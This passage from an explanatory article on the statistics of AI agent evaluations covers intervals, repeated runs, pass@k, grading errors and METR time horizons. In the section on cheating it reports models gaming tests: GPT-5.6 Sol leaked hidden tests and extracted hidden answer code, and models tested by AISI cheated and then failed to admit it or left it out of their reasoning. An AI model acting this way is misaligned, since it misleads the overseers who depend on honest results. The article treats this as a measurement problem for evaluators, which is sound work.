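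The simple theory predicts these errors. The pooled interval should be too narrow for new problems by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.74), or 2.0, and too wide for the fixed set by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.74), also 2.0. When Zhou and colleagues simulated data resembling three of the models, nominal 95% pooled intervals contained the average for the wider class only 60% to 72% of the time, but they almost always contained the fixed-set average.

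Correct intervals also make models harder to rank. With intervals for performance on new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the study's leaderboard were too close to separate. Some of those pairs may well differ on the 99 problems themselves, but that is a narrower claim. Ye considers the fixed set of problems the right target for reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. When the problems stand in for a population of tasks, Ye considers the wider class the right target. The wider class takes more care to define. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent LeetCode problems instead of a random sample, and admit that treating these problems as a sample from a population is an idealisation.

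### How large is the intraclass correlation in practice?

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* measured ρ for agents that use tools. It covered GAIA's 165 validation questions, which require reasoning, web search and other tools, and 50 FRAMES questions, which require combining facts from several documents. Most models had 64 runs per question, and another language model graded the answers.

| Questions | Model | Success rate | ρ |
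|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| GAIA Level 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| GAIA Level 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

Both models could search the web. On FRAMES, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model set-ups, so the value of 0.6 in the worked example is typical for agents.

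Repeated runs can add little information, as GPT-5's Level 3 result shows. GPT-5 ran 64 times on each of 26 questions, for 1,664 runs in total. The design effect is about 41, so these runs give about as much information about the wider class of questions as 41 independent runs would. The paper's 95% interval for the success rate is therefore wide, from 28% to 60%. The paper also gives a standard error formula that divides by the total number of runs, which would narrow the interval to 42% to 47%. That formula contradicts the paper's own variance split, so it is not safe to reuse.

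The paper treats ρ as a measure of an agent's consistency, with values above 0.75 counting as good, and concludes that GPT-5 is both more capable and more consistent than GPT-4o on Level 3. Its figures don't support the claim about consistency. They imply a within-task variance of about 0.094 for GPT-5 and 0.044 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5's results varied more between runs of the same question. GPT-5's ρ is higher only because its success rates also differed more between questions. GPT-4o's results varied little between runs because it failed nearly every time.

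Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* uses a more direct measure of consistency, (2p̂ − 1)² for each task. It equals 1 when all runs agree and 0 when exactly half succeed. Because it equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), its average depends only on the within-task variance. By this measure, GPT-4o would score about 0.83 on Level 3 and GPT-5 about 0.62. The measure overstates consistency when there are few runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but after five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because the observed rate varies around 50% by chance.

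### More tasks or more runs?

If new tasks are freely available, every additional run should go to a new one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives an example with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

Running each task many times, rather than once, can divide the variance for the wider class of tasks by at most 1/ρ. For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study, this narrows the interval by no more than 14%. They used a low temperature of 0.3, and about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. A higher temperature or more problems of middling difficulty would make repetition more useful.

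New tasks are not free, however. Someone has to write them, check them and keep them out of the models' training data. If a new task costs C and a run costs c, then m tasks with r runs each cost m × (C + r × c). Minimising the variance for a given budget leads to

r = √( (σ_w² / σ_b²) × (C / c) ).

With ρ = 0.6, the first ratio is 2/3, so ten runs per task are optimal when a new task costs as much as 150 runs. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy is $168 a run, so 150 runs cost about $25,000. A realistic simulated network could easily cost more than that to build, so ten or twelve runs on each of a few networks can be a sensible use of money even for someone interested in networks in general. The interval will still be wide, because there are only a few networks.

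For much cheaper tasks, two or three runs each are usually enough. Zhou and colleagues recommend this many mainly because an evaluator with only one run per task can't separate the two variances, and so can't calculate the narrower interval for the fixed set.

### How many times to repeat a whole benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues studied a fixed set of tasks, the 500 programming problems in SWE-Bench Verified. They made 120 sweeps, running every problem once per sweep, for a total of 60,000 runs. The standard deviation between identical sweeps ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5.

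Bjarnason and colleagues used these figures to calculate how many sweeps of each agent are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the 5% significance level.

| Improvement | Low variation (0.7 points) | Median (1.5 points) | High variation (1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 percentage points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 percentage points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

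At the median, detecting a gain of one percentage point takes 36 × 500 = 18,000 runs of each agent. A rise from 31% to 33% after one sweep of each version is therefore very weak evidence that a change improved the agent.

The variation would be even larger if each sweep used different problems. Over ten sweeps of the same problems, the model DeepSWE-preview, running in the agent program R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For 500 independent runs at 34.4%, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The gap implies a ρ of about 0.5, though ten sweeps allow only a rough estimate.

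By the same calculation, the choice of the 500 problems adds a standard error of about 1.5 points to any estimate for similar programming problems, and more sweeps do not reduce it. This error affects a comparison of two agents less, because both attempt the same problems and an unusually hard set lowers both scores. But if one agent does much better than the other on some problems and worse on others, a gain that 36 sweeps establish for these 500 problems may still disappear on a different 500.

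### What NIST AI 800-3 recommends

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which gives the two averages official names. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. Evaluators often publish one score without stating which they mean. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy (NIST, *New Report*).

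The report also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. A simple model of this kind gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and sets

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = ability − difficulty.

An AI model with an ability of 1 would then have a 73% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws, usually from a bell curve, and estimates the abilities and the curve's spread from all the results together.

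Keller and colleagues tested this approach on simulated data and on the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, but its intervals were narrower. It also estimated each question's difficulty, which can expose faulty questions. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

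Mixed models also separate the variance between runs of the same question from the variance between questions. The tested models averaged about 83% on two groups of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. One group, "Penguins in a Table", asks about the contents of small tables, and the other, "Formal Fallacies", asks whether arguments are valid. The table questions had more consistent results across runs of the same question, but their success rates varied more from question to question. Repeated runs therefore improve an estimate for the wider class of questions more on Formal Fallacies than on Penguins in a Table.

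The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. The simple version above assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve and that the order of difficulty is the same for every AI model. Runs of the same question also have to be independent once its difficulty is taken into account. NIST notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. They can't use the data to check whether the questions represent the wider class, because they have no results for the missing questions. Ten tasks are also too few to verify the shape of the curve, so a much narrower interval from a mixed model would be suspect.

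### pass@k and pass^k

Users often care about several attempts at the same task. An attacker who can try a network five times needs only one success, while a company that has an agent process the same kind of order every day needs it to succeed every time. For these cases, evaluators report pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. For one task with true rate p and independent runs,

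pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

For a set of tasks, the evaluator computes these values for each task and then averages them. The average success rate isn't enough to determine either value. For example, a model that always succeeds at the first of two tasks and never at the second has the same 50% average success rate as a model that succeeds half of the time at both.

| | pass@2 | pass^2 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
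|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks at 100% and 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both tasks at 50% | 75% | 25% | 97% | 3% |

The first model's success rate stays the same whether it gets more attempts or has to repeat a success. The second almost always succeeds eventually but almost never succeeds five times in a row. For two runs, the models differ only because of the between-task variance σ_b², since pass^2 is μ² + σ_b² and pass@2 is 1 − (1 − μ)² − σ_b².

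Real agents fall between these extremes. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all 500 problems had the same success rate, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. If the agent solved each problem either every time or never, both would be 34.4%. Princeton University also reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for all 15 agents in its tracker.

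Putting an observed rate into the formulas gives biased estimates for small samples. With seven successes in ten runs, it gives a pass^5 estimate of 0.7^5, or 17%. The standard method instead counts the groups of five that can be formed from the ten runs. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 groups, C(7, 5) = 21 contain only successes, so the estimate is 8%. For pass@k, the estimate is 1 minus the share of groups of k runs that contain only failures.

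With a single task, the confidence interval for p converts directly into an interval for either measure, because both rise with p. The older checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, which gives an estimated pass@5 of 92%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for p is 7% to 65%, which converts to 29% to 99.5% for pass@5. If the estimate is right, an attacker with five attempts would probably succeed at least once, but the ten runs are also compatible with a model that usually fails all five.

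The counting method works only when k is no larger than the number of runs per task. Ye shows that for larger k, the results can give a useful lower bound on pass@k but hardly any upper bound when some tasks have no successes. A model that failed a task ten times may still have a 1% success rate on it, and would then almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

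## Which runs and which successes should be counted?

The formulas for intervals and bounds use only two counts, successes and runs. Decisions about which runs to include and which of them succeeded can change a bound more than the choice of formula does.

### Runs that never finished

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its finished runs on Zero Energy. An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run, and the lower bound on its success rate depends on how the evaluator treats that run.

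| Treatment of the interrupted run | Count | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 11 of 11 | 76% |
| Counted as a failure | 11 of 12 | 66% |
| Counted as a success | 12 of 12 | 78% |

The model clears a 50% threshold in all three cases. It clears 70% only if the evaluator doesn't count the interrupted run as a failure.

Excluding the run is right if the interruption had nothing to do with how the run was going. Mathur calls the problem unrelated, which supports the 76% figure. But even random outages can distort the count, because long runs are more likely to be interrupted and failing runs are often the longest. Suppose a model succeeds half of the time, a success takes 10 hours, a failing run continues to a 60-hour limit, and the server crashes at random once every 50 hours on average. About 82% of the successful runs finish before a crash, but only 30% of the failing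 ones do. Among the finished runs, the success rate is 73% instead of 50%.

With one lost run in twelve, this effect can only be small, and the 66% bound covers the worst case. The effect matters more when many runs are missing. If a model succeeds in 24 of 30 runs and the other six crash, the bound is 88% with the crashed runs excluded and 64% with them counted as failures. In such cases, an evaluator should publish both bounds and investigate the crashes.

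A run that reaches its time or token limit without success has failed under the stated conditions. If evaluators excluded such runs as incomplete, a model that stops only when it reaches its goal would appear to succeed 100% of the time. A run also counts as a failure if the model caused the crash, for example by breaking the machine it was working on. Evaluators can replace a run lost to an outside fault, but they should write down what qualifies as an outside fault before seeing any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to look for faults only when a run is going badly.

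### Runs that succeeded by cheating

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published three very different measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. To estimate the time horizon, METR runs the model on software tasks of known length, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

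GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same agent program.

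| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that these tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the upper limit rose to 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour figure has the narrowest interval, but it does not account for uncertainty about whether METR detected cheating correctly or should have counted it as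 failure. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

The same problem arises with a single task. Suppose a model attempts it 20 times, succeeding 9 times and failing 3 times without cheating, and passing the other 8 times by cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Count | Observed rate | One-sided 95% lower bound |
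|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26% |
| Discarded | 9 of 12 | 75% | 47% |
| Counted as successes | 17 of 20 | 85% | 66% |

The 45% is how often the model does the task by permitted means, which is what a company needs to know before giving it real work. It may understate what the model can do, because we can't tell from a run that ends in a shortcut whether an honest attempt would have worked. The 85% is how often the model gets past the grader. The 75% estimates the honest success rate only if the model would have done equally well in the runs where it cheated. That is doubtful, since a model may well cheat when it is stuck.

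The better remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task, because more runs in the same environment won't settle which row is right. If a capability evaluation isn't rerun this way, counting detected cheating as failure is a reasonable default, provided the evaluator also reports how many runs were affected.

All three rules also depend on detecting the cheating, because an undetected case counts as a success under each of them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis of hacking tests attempted to cheat some of the time. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked afterwards, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI used a language model to search the records of the runs and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. For its published capability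 results, AISI also reviews the records by hand.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. If a model cheats in 5% of its runs, the formula for a perfect record gives a 60% chance that an evaluator who reads ten of them will find no cheating.

It isn't always clear what counts as cheating, particularly in hacking tests, where finding an unplanned way in is part of the skill. On Zero Energy, for example, Help Net Security explains that a setup error in the simulated router let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI still counted the runs as successes, which seems fair for attacks from that starting position, since the models had to carry out the rest of the attack themselves.

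### Errors in grading

A grader can also be wrong about an honest run. Let a be the probability that it passes a run that really failed, and b the probability that it fails a run that really succeeded. The expected share of passes, g, is then

g = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a.

For example, take a true success rate of 90%, a = 10% and b = 5%. In 1,000 runs, the model succeeds 900 times, and the grader wrongly rejects 45 of these successes. It also wrongly accepts 10 of the 100 failures. The evaluator sees 865 passes, or 86.5%. This is too low, even though the grader is more likely to misjudge a failure than a success, because there are nine times as many successes to misjudge. At a true rate of 20%, the same grader would pass 27% of runs, which is too high.

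An evaluator who knows a and b can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (g − a) / (1 − a − b).

If this grader passes 90% of a model's runs, the corrected estimate is 0.80 / 0.85, or 94%. The same conversion works for bounds. The lower bound for 12 passes in 12 runs is 78%, and it falls to 75% if the grader might accept 10% of failures. This assumes b = 0, which is cautious because any larger b would raise the corrected lower bound. Zero Energy hardly needs the correction, because the model had to produce an administrator account's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), which is practically impossible to get right by luck.

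Small grading errors have a large effect on tests that permit no failures. In the 29-run test for a 90% threshold, a model with a true success rate of 99% passes 75% of the time if grading is perfect. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of successes and accepts 10% of failures, the model passes only 17% of the time. If the grader instead accepts 20% of failures and never rejects a success, a model with a true rate of exactly 90% passes 8.9% of the time, up from 4.7% with perfect grading.

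The evaluator has to estimate the grader's error rates by checking a sample of runs by hand, so they are uncertain too. Estimating a requires failed runs, and a strong model produces few. If a model fails 10 of 100 runs and the grader catches all ten failures, a could still be as high as 26% by the usual 95% bound. With only a dozen runs, grading every one by hand is better than correcting for a grader whose error rates are poorly known.

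*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends reading failed runs in particular. This is a good way to find broken tasks, but correcting only the failures biases the score upward. In the example with 1,000 runs, an evaluator who reviews only the failures will restore the 45 successes that were wrongly rejected but miss the 10 failures that were wrongly accepted. The score rises from 86.5% to 91%, above the true rate of 90%. Successes need the same scrutiny, especially because runs that passed by cheating are counted among them.

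The formula treats grading errors as random, but many come from faults in the task and recur in every run. If 5 of 100 tasks have a wrong answer key that rejects correct solutions, a model that solves everything scores 95%. Repeating the benchmark only narrows the confidence interval around 95%, when the true success rate is 100%. AISI describes a more extreme case, a hacking task that it had accidentally made impossible, so that every failure reflected the setup rather than the model's ability.

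Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. These errors distorted both the success rate and the researchers' measure of whether agents could predict their own failures, because an agent that was rightly confident looked overconfident whenever the answer key was wrong. On a subset of tasks without the known errors, this measure improved for almost every agent.

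An evaluator who discovers a faulty task should remove it for all models, including those that passed it. Removing it only for models that failed it would be another way of choosing results after seeing them.

### The best of many results

Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks five times each, and its true success rate is 80% on every task. It has a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of succeeding on all five attempts at any one task, so the evaluator should expect six or seven perfect records by chance. It would be wrong to report these as the tasks the model has mastered, because the model is no better at them than at the others. In five new runs on each, it would repeat the perfect record on only about a third of them.

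The lower bound for five successes in five runs is 55%, which is still correct for these tasks. But it fails when the model is weaker. If the true rate were 50% on all 20 tasks, there would be a 47% chance of at least one perfect record, and for every such record the bound would wrongly put the success rate above 50%. The 5% error probability applies to a task that the evaluator chose in advance, not to the task with the best record out of 20.

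One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tasks, which leaves 0.25% for each of 20 tasks. The lower bound for five successes in five runs then falls from 55% to 0.0025^(1/5), or 30%. To get a lower bound above 50% for the best task, the evaluator needs nine successes in a row instead of five. A bound above 90% takes 57 instead of 29.

The other remedy is to use the first results only to choose a task and then make fresh runs. The ordinary formula applies to the new runs alone, because the original five successes are the reason the task was chosen. Five new successes in a row are enough to place the task's success rate above 50%. This takes 105 runs in total, while nine runs on each of the 20 tasks would take 180.

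Evaluators also select among prompts and settings before the final test. If ten prompts all have a true success rate of 70% and each is run ten times, the highest observed rate will be about 90% on average. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to choose prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. It calls ignoring this separation one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities.

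An evaluator with only one large simulated network cannot split it this way. Fresh runs with the chosen prompt keep luck in the earlier runs from inflating the estimate, but the prompt may still suit that network unusually well. The result is then a fair estimate of the prompt's success rate on that network, but it is probably optimistic for other networks.

### A success rate belongs to its conditions

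GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy depended on how long AISI let it work. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget, and the median run took 15.4 hours. If AISI had stopped every run at 15.4 hours, about six of the 12 would have succeeded, with a lower bound of 25%. If it had stopped them at five hours, none would have succeeded. A model that knows it has less time may work differently, so the actual counts might have differed. More runs with a five-hour limit would measure the five-hour success rate more precisely, but they wouldn't show that the model usually succeeds within a day.

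Budgets also affect how many runs can be counted. AISI tested several older models on The Last Ones with an average of 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 up to 100 million. A run that stops at 10 million tokens without finishing the attack is a failure at that budget, but it is unfinished at the larger one, and counting it as a failure there would make the model look weaker than the evidence supports. A run that continues to 100 million tokens can count towards both rates, because the evaluator can check whether it had succeeded by 10 million.

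An agent's success rate also depends on how the instructions are worded. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents often cope well with technical faults, such as a failed connection, yet fail when the same request is phrased differently. A thousand runs with one prompt give a precise success rate for that prompt. To estimate the success rate on requests that real users would write, the evaluator has to vary the wording, just as estimating performance on a class of tasks requires more than one task. METR believes that the prompts and task instructions can also influence how often a model cheats.

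Even the model's name may not be specific enough. The International Network points out that providers can run the same model with different context lengths (the amount of text it can take in at once) or at lower numerical precision, which can materially change its capabilities. The target's configuration is also part of the test conditions. On Zero Energy, the Windows systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well in the simulation.

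### What a report has to state

In January 2026, CAISI, part of NIST, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft's recommended practices include quantifying uncertainty, considering publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and qualifying claims. The draft also lists releasing full records of the runs as an emerging practice.

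The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University want it to require several runs and to have reports show how much the results of each task varied. Publishing the counts for each task is the most useful of these suggestions for recomputing a bound, because a reader can calculate everything else from the counts but cannot recover them from an average.

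A reader who wants to recompute a bound and judge whether it applies needs the following:

- for each task, the number of runs started, and how many succeeded, failed or ended without a result,
- the reason for every missing or excluded run, and whether the evaluator set the rule for exclusions in advance,
- how the evaluator graded the runs and looked for cheating, how many successes were in dispute, and how they were counted,
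- how many tasks, models, prompts and settings the evaluator tried, including those left out of the final results,
- what determined the number of runs, since a test that stops on good results needs a different bound,
- the model version, provider, tools, prompt, safeguards, and time and token limits,
- the confidence level, the method, and whether the bound is one-sided.

Most of this takes little extra work if the evaluator plans for it. The International Network recommends keeping full logs and labelling each run as debugging, development or final test, which makes it hard to report a lucky trial run as a final result. It also describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their approach before collecting data, as best practice for AI evaluations.

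Security concerns are a weak reason to leave out the counts. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, tells evaluators to document their methods and report uncertainty, but to withhold details that could enable misuse. The full record of a successful attack on Zero Energy could fall under that exception. But an attacker gains nothing from learning that GPT-6 Astra started 12 runs, succeeded in 11 and lost one to an infrastructure fault. With those counts, a reader can calculate the lower confidence bound as 76% if the lost run is excluded, or 66% if it is counted as a failure.

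## Can tests establish 99% reliability?

Tests can establish 99% reliability on a single task. If a model succeeds in all of 299 independent runs, we can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is above 99%. Users more often want to know whether a model is 99% reliable at a kind of work, such as programming jobs that take a person an hour. In a January 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa, who helped develop METR's time horizon method, writes that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. METR publishes time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%, but not at 99%.

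### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons, such as the disputed figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, are in human working time, and the model itself usually works several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a March 2026 note by METR on its modelling assumptions describe the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If there is no successful attempt, a researcher usually estimates the time.
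2. The model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR grades each run as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and reads off the lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.
4. To get a confidence interval, METR resamples its data. It draws groups of similar tasks at random, then tasks within each group, then runs of each task, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

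The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β ).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the length at which the model reaches any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At p = 50% the bracket equals 1, so t = h. At p = 80% it equals 1/4. METR's March 2026 figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.6.

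The curve gives the average success rate for tasks of similar length, and the rate on an individual task can be far from that average. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why 50% is the easiest level to measure

Suppose an evaluator does n runs on tasks near the length where a model succeeds with probability p. The observed success rate has a standard error of √( p(1 − p) / n ). To convert this into an error in task length, we divide by the slope of the curve at that point, which is β × p(1 − p) for each unit of ln(t). This gives

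standard error of ln(t) = 1 / ( β × √( n × p(1 − p) ) ).

The error in the estimated task length is smallest at p = 50%, where the curve is steepest. Near 99% the curve is almost flat, so a tiny error in the success rate becomes a large error in the length. The next table shows how many runs each horizon needs, relative to the 50% horizon, for the same precision.

| Success rate | Runs needed, relative to 50% |
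|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 2.8 |
| 99% | 25 |

The calculation assumes that the evaluator has enough different tasks of the right length and that every task works. Faulty tasks distort the measured failure rate much more when a model is 99% reliable than when it is 50% reliable. If setup mistakes make 2% of tasks impossible, a model that solves half of the working tasks scores 49%, while a model that solves 99% of them scores 97%, so its apparent failure rate rises from 1% to about 3%.

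### What a 99% time horizon would take

Even the 50% time horizon is imprecise. Kwa gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Earlier intervals extended by a factor of about two in each direction, but they widened as models began to solve most of the long tasks.

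Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page based on METR's data file as of October 2026, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The upper limit is now about 4 times the lower one, down from 11 times, although METR also changed its software and corrected its fitting method in the meantime.

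The 80% figure needs more caution, because METR doesn't estimate it separately. The curve has only two parameters, h and β, so results on tasks of every length affect both horizons. Kwa points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very hard tasks, those it solves about 20% of the time. The extra successes make the curve shallower, which lowers the predicted success rate on easier tasks even if the model does as well on them as before. He would prefer a more flexible curve that fits the top and bottom separately, but METR has too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of additional parameters.

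Kwa says METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths to measure a 99% time horizon. He gives no derivation, but the number is close to the 299 runs required by the formula for a test with no failures. Running fewer tasks repeatedly is not a substitute.

METR's whole suite has about 230 tasks, which take humans from one second to more than 20 hours. Covering tasks from one minute to 16 hours, with one band for each doubling of length, would require ten bands of about 300 tasks each, or about 3,000 in total. Even then, a model with a true success rate of 99.5% would have only a 22% chance of completing a given band without a failure.

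Kwa's other condition is that far less than 1% of the tasks have errors in their grading or setup. If the benchmark had enough faulty tasks to cap every score at 98%, the estimated 99% time horizon of every model would be zero. If the grading rejects correct work on 1% of tasks, a model that never makes a mistake has only a 5% chance of passing all 299 tasks in the perfect-record test. With one such task in 1,000, its chance is still only 74%. Faults do occur in practice. METR changed or removed tasks in January because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat.

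METR adds that measuring a 99% horizon would require very short tasks, which are harder to design and time. It expects the horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those have grown at similar rates. This is plausible, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, since both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. A user also couldn't work out the current 99% horizon from its growth rate alone.

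### How far the choice of curve moves the result

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalises each result by the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave it, so a failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success counts ten times as heavily as one where it predicted 50%. These heavily penalised failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which tends to raise a strong model's 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon.

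In a March 2026 test, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that every run on a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR also fitted a range of other curves to the real results. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices of curve changed the estimated 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The curve that best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope, which makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. METR's data therefore provide little evidence about which of two models with equal 50% horizons is more reliable on short tasks.

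The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in November, finds that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Errors of this kind matter much less for the trend over several years than for a claim about one model.

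Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. If a model's success rate is also nearly constant over that range, a slight change in the data could move a high-reliability horizon from 30 minutes to 2 minutes. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices, under which the 50% horizon mostly stayed within the published interval.

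### When models pass nearly everything

Evaluators can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails often enough. If it succeeds at every length, the curve never falls to 50%, and the best-fitting h is infinite. Claude Mythos Preview came close to this in METR's tests in spring 2026. METR reported a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long.

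Five tasks are far too few to show high reliability at that length, however many times the model repeats them. If a model solved all five every time, and the five were a random sample of such tasks, the lower confidence bound on the share it can solve would be 55%.

AISI had the same difficulty with its suite of short hacking tasks, the longest of which takes an expert about 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. By the same reasoning, this implies that the model can solve more than 61% of similar tasks. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable over time and lowers success rates. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

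Some evaluators have responded with harder tests. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even its enlarged suite nearly saturated. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

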